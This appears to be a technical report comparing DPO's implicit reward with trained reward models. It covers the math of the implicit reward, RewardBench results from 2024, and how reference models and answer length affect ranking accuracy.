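# How accurately DPO's implicit rewards rank answers, compared with trained reward models

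## Two ways to score an answer: a trained reward model and a DPO policy's probability ratio

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the judgements.

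A model trained with DPO can also score answers, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The score is based on the ratio between the probability the trained model gives an answer and the probability the same model gave it before DPO training, so an answer whose probability has risen a lot scores high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes DPO as still modelling reward, with this ratio replacing the separate reward model.

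If this score ranks answers as accurately as a purpose-built reward model, anyone who has run DPO can use it to label new pairs of answers for another round of training, without training a separate reward model. This procedure is known as iterative DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, point out that the score's accuracy also matters for the DPO-trained model itself. The model is optimal only for the reward that its own probabilities encode, so errors in that reward are also errors in what the model has learned to write.

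### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Both kinds of score are learned from the same data, preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one chosen ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). The labels come from human annotators or, in many newer datasets, from a strong language model such as GPT-4. In its basic form, a pair records which answer was better but not by how much. Turning these labels into numerical scores requires an assumption about how judgements depend on scores.

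The usual assumption is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The items could be chess players, brands of coffee or answers to a prompt. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about the difference between two scores:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

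Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both does not change these probabilities. The derivation of the implicit reward relies on this property. The assumption is strong because it puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a population of annotators who mostly favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

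Training then means finding scores under which the recorded judgements are as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over the training set. A tie costs about 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen answer costs 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected answer costs 2.13, so most of the pressure in training comes from pairs that the current scores rank wrongly. Nothing in this loss specifies how a network should compute $r$, and that is the one place where the two kinds of reward part ways.

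### The explicit reward model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its main network, the backbone, turns a sequence of tokens into a vector called a hidden representation. A final matrix, with one row for every token in the vocabulary, converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

An explicit reward model keeps the backbone and swaps the final matrix for a single vector. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write its score as an inner product:

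$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt together with the complete answer, and $u$ is the added output layer, called a linear head. The network runs over the whole text once and returns one number instead of next-token probabilities, so it scores text but does not generate it. Training on the Bradley–Terry loss usually adjusts both the head and the backbone beneath it. According to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, developers either append the new layer to the language model or replace the model's last decoding layers with it.

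### Deriving the implicit reward

The second kind of score comes out of the mathematics of RLHF's reinforcement-learning stage. In that stage the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training started. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the policy's answers, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a learned reward is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that maximizes the reward without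 this penalty tends to find bad answers that score well.

This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues build on it. Put both terms under one average, so that the policy maximizes the expected value of $r(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of the expected value of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

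Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity $Z(x)$, called the partition function, is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the expression to minimize leaves

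$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$. It starts from the reference model's probabilities, raising them for answers with a high reward and lowering them for the rest.

As a recipe for training this is useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

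$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\Big)$$

The optimal policy for any reward function therefore determines that function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

### Why the partition function drops out

Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference. The intractable term cancels. With $\ell(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$, what is left is

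$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta\,\big(\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)\big)$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss. It is the same loss that trains an explicit reward model, with a different formula for $r$, and minimizing it adjusts the policy's own probabilities. The remaining term, $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$, is the implicit reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes through the same cancellation for diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step.

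The $Z$ term cancels only between answers to the same prompt. If answer A to one question has an implicit reward of 2 and answer B to another question has 1, A is not necessarily the better answer, because the two prompts have different and unknown values of $Z$. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reward models hold up under perturbed inputs, therefore drops the term only when it compares answers to the same prompt. Explicit reward models have a similar weakness. Their training loss also depends only on score differences within a prompt, so the data do not fix the level of the scores from one prompt to the next.

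A language model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Computing an implicit reward takes one such sum from the policy and one from the reference model, so scoring requires both models, whereas an explicit reward model can score an answer by itself. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, still scores DPO-trained models by this log-ratio and lists the two-model requirement.

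Razin and colleagues stress that the two designs differ very little. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The main difference is that a trained reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the finished text, while DPO's implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the specific tokens in that text.

Lin and colleagues write EXRM for the explicit reward model and DPORM for the reward implied by DPO, while Razin and colleagues write EX-RM and IM-RM for the same two. From here on, this report uses "explicit reward model" and "implicit reward".

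### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, with the following log-probabilities under the DPO-trained policy and under its reference model.

| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −44 | +4 | 0.4 |
| B | −30 | −31 | +1 | 0.1 |

Training multiplied A's probability by about 55 ($e^4$) and B's by about 2.7 ($e^1$). A therefore has the higher implicit reward and ranks above B. The rewards differ by 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A over B is about 57%.

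The policy's own probabilities rank B above A instead. Its log-probability is −30 for B and −40 for A, so it is about 22,000 times more likely to write exactly B than exactly A. B may be shorter or use more common words, in which case the reference model already gave it a high probability for the same reasons. Dividing by the reference probability removes this advantage and leaves the change that preference training made. Some evaluators lack the reference model and rank by the policy's probabilities alone, which would reverse the ranking here.

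Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ as their default, whereas Lin and colleagues trained with 0.03. Scoring the table's numbers with $\beta = 0.03$ would put the predicted preference for A at 52%, and $\beta = 1$ would put it at 95%. A wins each time because, at scoring time, $\beta$ scales every difference by the same positive factor and cannot change its sign. Changing $\beta$ during training does matter, because it leads to a different policy and so to different log-ratios.

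An answer can also have the higher implicit reward even if training made it less probable. If training had lowered A's log-probability from −44 to −50 and B's from −31 to −45, the log-ratios would be −6 and −14, and A would still have the higher reward. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability has changed from its starting value compared with the rejected answer's.

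### What the 2023 equivalence claim covers

The theoretical case for treating the implicit reward as a real reward model depends on a theorem in the 2023 paper. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preference between any two answers to a prompt, because the extra term cancels. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra term multiplies the numerator of $\pi^*$ and the partition function by the same factor. The theorem is that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$.

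The proof starts with any reward function $r$ and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from it. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result is equivalent to $r$. By the formula for the optimal policy, the result also equals $\beta \log[\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. The proof assumes only that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. In principle, then, a policy's probability ratio can express any ranking that an explicit reward model can.

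The theorem concerns which rewards exist and the policy at an ideal optimum. It does not determine which reward a training run will find. A training set specifies the preferred answer in a finite number of pairs, and very many scoring functions agree on all of those pairs but disagree about answers outside them. Which of these functions training finds depends on how correcting one answer's score changes the scores of other answers. Razin and colleagues trace this effect mainly to hidden representations for the explicit reward model and to the exact tokens for the implicit reward. Two models could therefore fit the training pairs equally well and still rank new pairs differently without contradicting the theorem.

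In their closing discussion, Rafailov and colleagues asked how DPO-trained policies behave on unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained through an explicit reward. Their early results suggested similar behaviour, and they called for a fuller study. Those results concerned the quality of the text the policies wrote, not their accuracy in ranking text written by others. A year later, Lin and colleagues wrote that the implicit reward can approximate an explicit reward model "in the limit", but that it was unclear how well the two match empirically. Theorists are still working out when the two methods are equivalent, as the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) indicates.

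### Ranking accuracy and the kinds of test data

The two methods can be compared by their ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success. With 150 pairs ranked correctly, 10 ties and 40 errors, the accuracy is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Exact ties are rare between trained models' scores, but every pair is tied at the start of DPO, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every log-ratio is zero. Counting each tie as half correct gives this untrained implicit reward an accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin flip, while counting ties as errors would give it 0%.

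Accuracy takes no account of margins. A win by 0.3 counts as much as a win by 30, which is what makes it possible to compare an inner product with a log-ratio when the two have no common scale. (It also means that accuracy cannot tell a confident reward model from one that barely separates the answers.)

Inconsistent labels limit the accuracy a scorer can reach. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the RewardBench benchmark, report that accuracy on older test sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, reaches at most 60 to 70% because annotators disagree with one another. A score of 65% may be close to the best possible on such data, but it would be poor on pairs in which one program works and the other has a bug. Raw accuracies from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between two scorers on the same pairs is usually more informative.

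The source of the test pairs matters at least as much. In-distribution pairs come from the same source as the training pairs but aren't used in training. Out-of-distribution pairs have prompts, answers or labels from a different source. Much of what reward models score in practice is out-of-distribution. As Lin and colleagues point out, a policy's answers move away from those in the original pairs as it trains, and iterative DPO often adds new prompts too.

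Lin and colleagues separate two changes that usually occur together. In a prompt shift, only the source of the prompts changes. For example, they train on summaries of Reddit posts and test on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same annotators. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same source, but a different model writes the answers. To create one, they take prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of chat preferences, have two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, and have GPT-4 label the resulting pairs.

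Razin and colleagues instead classify shifts by content. Under a token-level shift, the test answers are similar in meaning to the training answers but use different words. They had GPT-4.1 produce such answers by paraphrasing the UltraFeedback test answers or translating them into French and Spanish. Under a domain shift, the subject matter changes, as when a reward model trained on general chat has to rank maths solutions or code.

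The two schemes overlap. A paraphrased test set changes only the answers, so it also fits Lin and colleagues' definition of a response shift. A test set's category depends on the model's training data. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the maths portion of RewardBench is a domain shift for a model trained on chat and a token-level shift for a model trained on other maths problems.

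## RewardBench in 2024: how DPO models ranked against trained classifiers

The first broad comparison of DPO's implicit rewards with trained reward models was RewardBench, a public leaderboard that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) opened on 20 March 2024. Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), describes it as the first benchmark for the reward models used in RLHF. Most of the benchmark's answer pairs come from outside the training data of the models it ranks, so its scores largely measure out-of-distribution accuracy.

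The RewardBench leaderboard ranks DPO models alongside explicit reward models, which Lambert and colleagues call classifiers because their training amounts to predicting which of two answers people prefer. By early 2024 developers had released more DPO models than classifiers, partly because DPO needs less computing power. Most of these DPO models were chatbots not built to score text. RewardBench uses the DPO models' implicit rewards to rank answers.

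### How the benchmark works

RewardBench has five sections. Ai2 assembled the first four for the benchmark and took the fifth, Prior Sets, from older preference datasets.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer, usually from a strong model | A clearly worse one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that follows the instruction | A plausible answer that is slightly worse or misses the point |
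| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request, or help with a harmless one | A harmful answer, or a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct maths solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | The answer people preferred | The other answer |

The Chat pairs are deliberately easy. In one subset, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Another subset pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. Their answers have almost the same average length, so favouring long text doesn't help a scorer. In a third, the chosen answers come from Tulu 2 70B DPO, which is also one of the DPO models on the leaderboard. It ranked all 95 pairs correctly, but so did several classifiers, so scoring its own answers probably made little difference.

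Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a test for language models that act as judges. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the rejected answer is often a good response to a slightly different instruction. For instance, if the prompt asks for three uses of vinegar, the rejected answer might be a polished account of how to make it.

The Safety section penalizes scorers for preferring harmful answers or needless refusals. In many of its pairs, the prompt asks for something dangerous or offensive, and the chosen answer refuses. In 250 others, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, and the chosen answer helps.

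RewardBench's Reasoning section covers 164 programming problems in each of six languages, plus 447 maths problems. The correct and faulty programs in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens. Each maths pair contains a reference solution and a wrong one from a fine-tuned GPT-4, and Lambert and colleagues caution that differences in format between the two could reveal which is correct.

Prior Sets combines Anthropic's helpfulness data, a small Anthropic set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP) and OpenAI's summarization data. Most of the labels come from people. The four sets count equally, so the 221 HHH pairs carry as much weight as the 9,000 pairs of summaries.

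The overall score is a weighted average in which Prior Sets count half as much as each of the other sections:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

For Tulu-2-DPO-70B this gives (97.5 + 60.5 + 83.9 + 74.1 + 26.4) / 4.5, or 76.1. A 20-point deficit on Prior Sets lowers a model's overall score by only 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the same deficit in any other section. This matters for DPO models because they did worst on Prior Sets.

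### The scores in June 2024

The table shows a selection of models from the June 2024 version of the paper by Lambert and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Classifier | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
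| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| StableLM-2-12B-chat | DPO | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | DPO | 74.7 | 95.0 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 78.7 | 50.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | 71.8 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | DPO | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

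ArmoRM, the leader, has 8 billion parameters and finished almost 13 points above Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which has 70 billion. The best DPO model was StableLM-2-12B-chat at 77.4, and seven classifiers scored higher. (The leaderboard also ranks general-purpose language models that developers prompt to judge answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of these, scored 88.1.)

DPO models and trained classifiers were about equally good on ordinary chat. Tulu-2-DPO-70B got 97.5% of the Chat pairs right, slightly more than the classifier ArmoRM. The widest consistent gap was on Prior Sets, where most DPO models scored between about 48 and 56 and the leading classifiers scored between about 71 and 75.

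### Failure on the older preference data

Lambert and colleagues make two statements about DPO models that seem to conflict but are about different sections of the benchmark. They write in the introduction that these models "fail to generalize" to popular preference test sets, and in an appendix that RewardBench results "flatter" recent DPO methods, except on Prior Sets.

The June table strongly supports the first. The highest Prior Sets score of any DPO model was 57.1, and only one classifier scored below that, at 57.0. No other section separates the two types of model this clearly.

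On the Stanford data, three DPO models scored below the 50% expected from guessing: Tulu-2-DPO-70B ranked 45.4% of pairs correctly, StableLM-2-12B-chat 37.4% and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat 34.0%. Scores this low mean that something in the implicit reward consistently favoured the answers people had ranked lower.

The seven DPO models in Contextual AI's Archangel series did not have this problem, scoring between 58.2% and 67.9% on the same data. They were among the weakest entries elsewhere, with overall scores of 49.7 to 57.3. So DPO training alone does not produce below-chance accuracy on the Stanford data, and the cause may be each model's training data.

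The paper also reports that performance varies more among DPO models than among classifiers, but the June scores only partly show this. On Chat, DPO models range more widely, from 35.5 to 97.5, compared with 61.7 to 99.4 for classifiers. On Reasoning, classifiers range more widely, from 32.8 to 97.3, compared with 41.4 to 90.4 for DPO models. These ranges depend heavily on which weak models are on the list.

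### Where the benchmark flattered DPO models

The first RewardBench leaderboard, in Ai2's launch post, ranked more than 30 models, and three of the top five were DPO models. An early results table in the RewardBench paper has the same five in the same order, with Starling-RM-34B first at 81.5 and Tulu-2-DPO-70B second at 77.0. Fifteen of the first twenty models in that table used DPO.

Those early scores gave all five sections equal weight. On the four new sections alone, Starling-RM-34B averaged 84.0 and Tulu-2-DPO-70B averaged 83.1, so a chatbot not trained as a scorer came within a point of the best classifier. By June, DPO models compared less favorably with classifiers. Without Prior Sets, StableLM-2-12B-chat averaged 81.0 and overtook two of the seven classifiers above it, but the other five still scored higher.

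DPO models did best relative to trained classifiers in the Chat Hard section. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2, higher than every classifier except ArmoRM. Its lead comes mainly from the Neighbor subset, in which the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 83.6% of those pairs correctly, and the three Tulu 2 models ranked between 70.9% and 71.6% correctly. ArmoRM reached 67.9%, and no other classifier got above 53.0%. The Tulu 2 models' advantage did not carry over to another subset, in which GPT-4 wrote the related instruction. They scored only 25.0% to 34.8% there, compared with 57.6% for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

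Qwen's result may reflect a tendency to rank polished answers lower, rather than an ability to identify better ones. Lambert and colleagues note that rejected answers in the trick pairs often look good on the surface, so a model with this tendency would win many of those pairs and lose the easy ones. On the easiest Chat pairs, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked Alpaca 7B's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's in 36 of 100 cases. The smallest model in the family, with half a billion parameters, did so in 91, yet it scored 62.9 on Chat Hard and beat Starling-RM-34B. Qwen's developers also did not document the reference model, and scoring with the wrong one can reduce a DPO model's accuracy to chance.

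### The effect of model size

The Tulu 2 and Qwen 1.5 families each include several model sizes, and Lambert and colleagues treat the training data as fixed within each family. Comparing models within a family therefore isolates the effect of size better than comparing models across the whole leaderboard.

| Family | Parameters | Overall | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO | 7B | 71.7 | 47.7 |
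| Tulu 2 DPO | 13B | 73.4 | 49.5 |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 70B | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 0.5B | 55.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 1.8B | 60.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 4B | 56.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 7B | 68.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 14B | 69.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 72B | 68.2 | 42.3 |

Tulu 2 improves steadily with size, mostly because its Safety score rises from 73.3 to 83.9. A tenfold increase in size adds about 5 points on Prior Sets, but the largest model still scores far below classifiers a tenth of its size, such as RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 75.3.

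In the Qwen family, the 72B model scored slightly below the 7B model overall, and accuracy on Prior Sets tended to fall as the models grew. Lambert and colleagues suggest that trouble with out-of-distribution data likely explains the uneven trend. The results for both families give little reason to think that a larger DPO model would have closed the gap on Prior Sets.

### Why a leaderboard compares models and not methods

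ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-70B differ in nearly everything that could affect accuracy, so the 13 points between them can't be attributed only to using a trained output layer instead of a probability ratio. One difference is the underlying language model. The three highest-scoring classifiers all build on Llama 3 8B, while Tulu 2 builds on the older Llama 2. The choice of base model can matter a lot even within one method. RM-Gemma-7B and RM-Mistral-7B, two classifiers of about the same size from the same developer, scored 68.5 and 79.3.

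Training data can matter just as much. According to Lambert and colleagues, the DPO models Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback preference data. Alpha scored 74.3 on Safety, while beta scored 61.0.

The problem is most serious on Prior Sets, because the older datasets also have training splits. The developers of some classifiers, including UltraRM-13B and PairRM, trained on those splits of the Anthropic, Stanford and OpenAI data. Much of Prior Sets is therefore in-distribution for those classifiers but out-of-distribution for a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. The results of one small classifier, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, named after Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, suggest how much this can help. It scored 75.7% on the helpfulness pairs, the best result of any model, even though its overall score of 48.8 was worse than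 guessing.

Developers also commonly train classifiers for one pass over the data and DPO models for more than one. DPO penalizes distance from the reference model, which ordinary classifier training does not. Lambert and colleagues list both differences for future work, so the leaderboard does not show how much either contributes.

Small gaps may also be due to chance. Lambert and colleagues report no error bars, but Chat Hard has only 456 pairs, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 3-point difference between Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Starling-RM-34B on that section is therefore not strong evidence that either is better.

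### The closest matches in the table

Some of these differences shrink when the models compared are the same size and have similar origins. Three pairs in the June results come reasonably close to matching in both respects. The table gives each model's average over the four new sections, weighted equally, and its Prior Sets score.

| Pair | Model | Type | Four new sections | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
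| Gemma, 7B | RM-Gemma-7B | Classifier | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | DPO | 68.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Classifier | 71.9 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu-2-DPO-7B | DPO | 74.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B models | UltraRM-13B | Classifier | 67.6 | 72.9 |
| | Tulu-2-DPO-13B | DPO | 76.4 | 49.5 |

The Gemma pair is the closest match. Judging by their names, both models start from Google's Gemma 7B. Their scores differ by about a point or less on each of the four new sections, including Chat Hard (49.8 and 49.6) and Safety (52.7 and 52.9). Their overall scores, 68.5 and 66.4, differ almost entirely because of a 19-point gap on Prior Sets.

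That gap also varies by source. RM-Gemma-7B leads by 18 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 25 on HHH and 34 on the Stanford data, but trails by about 2 on the summaries. This seems to be because the training data resembled the first three sources but not the summaries, although the scores alone cannot confirm it. If classifiers were generally better at judging unfamiliar answers, RM-Gemma-7B would be expected to have some lead on the summaries too.

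Among the Llama 2 models, Starling-RM-7B-alpha beats Tulu-2-DPO-7B by 13 to 38 points on all four older datasets, even though the Starling classifiers did not train on the Prior Sets' training splits. Familiarity with those datasets therefore can't explain the whole gap. But the two models also learned from different preference data and had different fine-tuning beforehand, so the rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to DPO.

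In the 13B pair, the DPO model is well ahead on the new sections, mostly because it scored 78.2 on Safety while UltraRM-13B scored 56.0. Lambert and colleagues describe UltraRM-13B as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety, so its low score reflects what its developers wanted it to reward.

These pairs suggest that much of the best classifiers' lead on the new sections came from newer base models and better data. The classifier has no meaningful advantage on those sections in any of the three pairs. On the older datasets, it wins by about 20 points every time, but the leaderboard results are not enough to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Separating them requires training both kinds of reward from the same model on the same preference pairs, as Lin and colleagues did in September 2024.

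### The leaderboard after its launch

After RewardBench launched, the best classifier score rose from 81.5 in the early table to 89.0 in June 2024, while the best DPO score rose from 77.0 to 77.4. These scores are only roughly comparable across the two dates because the way Prior Sets count changed. Seven classifiers scored above every DPO model in June, and six of them had not been in the early top twenty. Excluding prompted judges, Tulu-2-DPO-70B dropped from second place to tenth, although its score fell by less than a point.

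Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, reviewed the benchmark in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* in mid-2024. The leaderboard then had about 100 models, and the top scores had passed 90%, whereas only one model had scored above 80% at release. The roundup gives no separate figures for DPO models, so it does not show whether any of them kept up. To match the top scores, a DPO model would have needed to score about 13 points higher than the best DPO result from June.

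Lambert wrote that openly available aligned models had changed little since their last major advance, the group of DPO models from autumn 2023. This may be one reason the DPO scores had stalled. Newer DPO models joined the leaderboard, including StableLM-2-12B-chat, the best DPO entry in June, but none scored close to the leading classifiers.

Lambert also acknowledged errors in the dataset and doubts about whether a high score leads to better results in RLHF. With the top models scoring above 90%, he thought the benchmark already needed a second version. Ai2's *Reward Bench* collection on Hugging Face lists the original leaderboard as still running, and Ai2 has a separate collection for RewardBench 2.

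## How the reference model and answer length change the implicit reward's accuracy

Scoring answers with the implicit reward requires both the DPO-trained policy and its reference model. Lambert and colleagues point out that the simplest code keeps both models in memory at once. An evaluator can save memory by running the models one after the other, but still has to run both on every answer.

The reference model can be harder to identify than to run. It may be a pretrained base model or a version already fine-tuned on example answers, and some releases don't make clear which. For example, the documentation for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models mentions DPO training but doesn't name the starting model.

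An evaluator who doesn't know the reference model can guess it, or can rank answers by the policy's probabilities alone. Lambert and colleagues found that both approaches made the rankings much less accurate.

### Using the wrong reference model

When Lambert and colleagues replaced the reference with a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

The reason is probably that the log-ratio is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −200 under the policy and −204 under the correct reference, for a log-ratio of +4. Another base model, trained on different text, might assign the same answer −185 or −230, which would make the log-ratio −15 or +30. The differences between the two base models are much larger than the change DPO made, and they have little to do with which answer is better.

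### Scoring without a reference

Lambert and colleagues also scored 14 DPO models with and without their reference models. Removing the reference model lowered every model's average accuracy over the four new sections of RewardBench, by between 4.5 and 18 points. Tulu-2-DPO-13B, for example, dropped from 78.8 to 62.9. The averages in this test differ from the leaderboard's, so only the changes are comparable. The table shows the change in points for eight of the models.

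| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | −18.0 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | −15.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | −15.6 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | −10.9 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | −7.9 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | −8.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
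| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | −6.6 | +30.7 | −29.1 | −30.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | −4.5 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Safety had the largest losses, averaging 28 points across all 14 models, followed by Chat Hard at 21. Reasoning changed little for most models and rose by about 3 points on average. Chat fell by 2 to 16 points for every model outside the Qwen family but rose by 25 to 36 points for the three Qwen models.

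Without a reference model, the averages were still between about 60 and 67, well above chance. So an evaluator who is unsure which reference model is right is probably better off using none than using the wrong one.

### How the reference offsets answer length

Lambert and colleagues explain that the policy's probabilities penalize long answers when there is no reference model. Each token adds a term of zero or less to an answer's log-probability, so every extra token tends to lower the total. If each token contributes −1 on average, a 50-token answer scores −50 and a 200-token answer scores −200, so the short answer ranks higher almost regardless of quality.

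The reference model's summed log-probability falls with length in much the same way. If it is −52 for the shorter answer and −203 for the longer one, their log-ratios are +2 and +3, so the longer answer ranks higher. Subtracting the reference model's sum cancels most of the length penalty, as in the earlier example of answers A and B.

The cancellation is incomplete because the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, which is called likelihood displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports an average log-ratio of −0.30 per token in a DPO run on Mistral 7B Instruct. At that rate, a 100-token answer scores −30 and a 300-token answer scores −90, so length still lowers an answer's score. The average for OLMo 7B was about half as large, at −0.16.

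### Checking the length explanation against the scores

The Reasoning results fit the length explanation well. The correct and buggy programs in a pair are nearly identical, so the reference model has little to correct, and removing it makes little difference.

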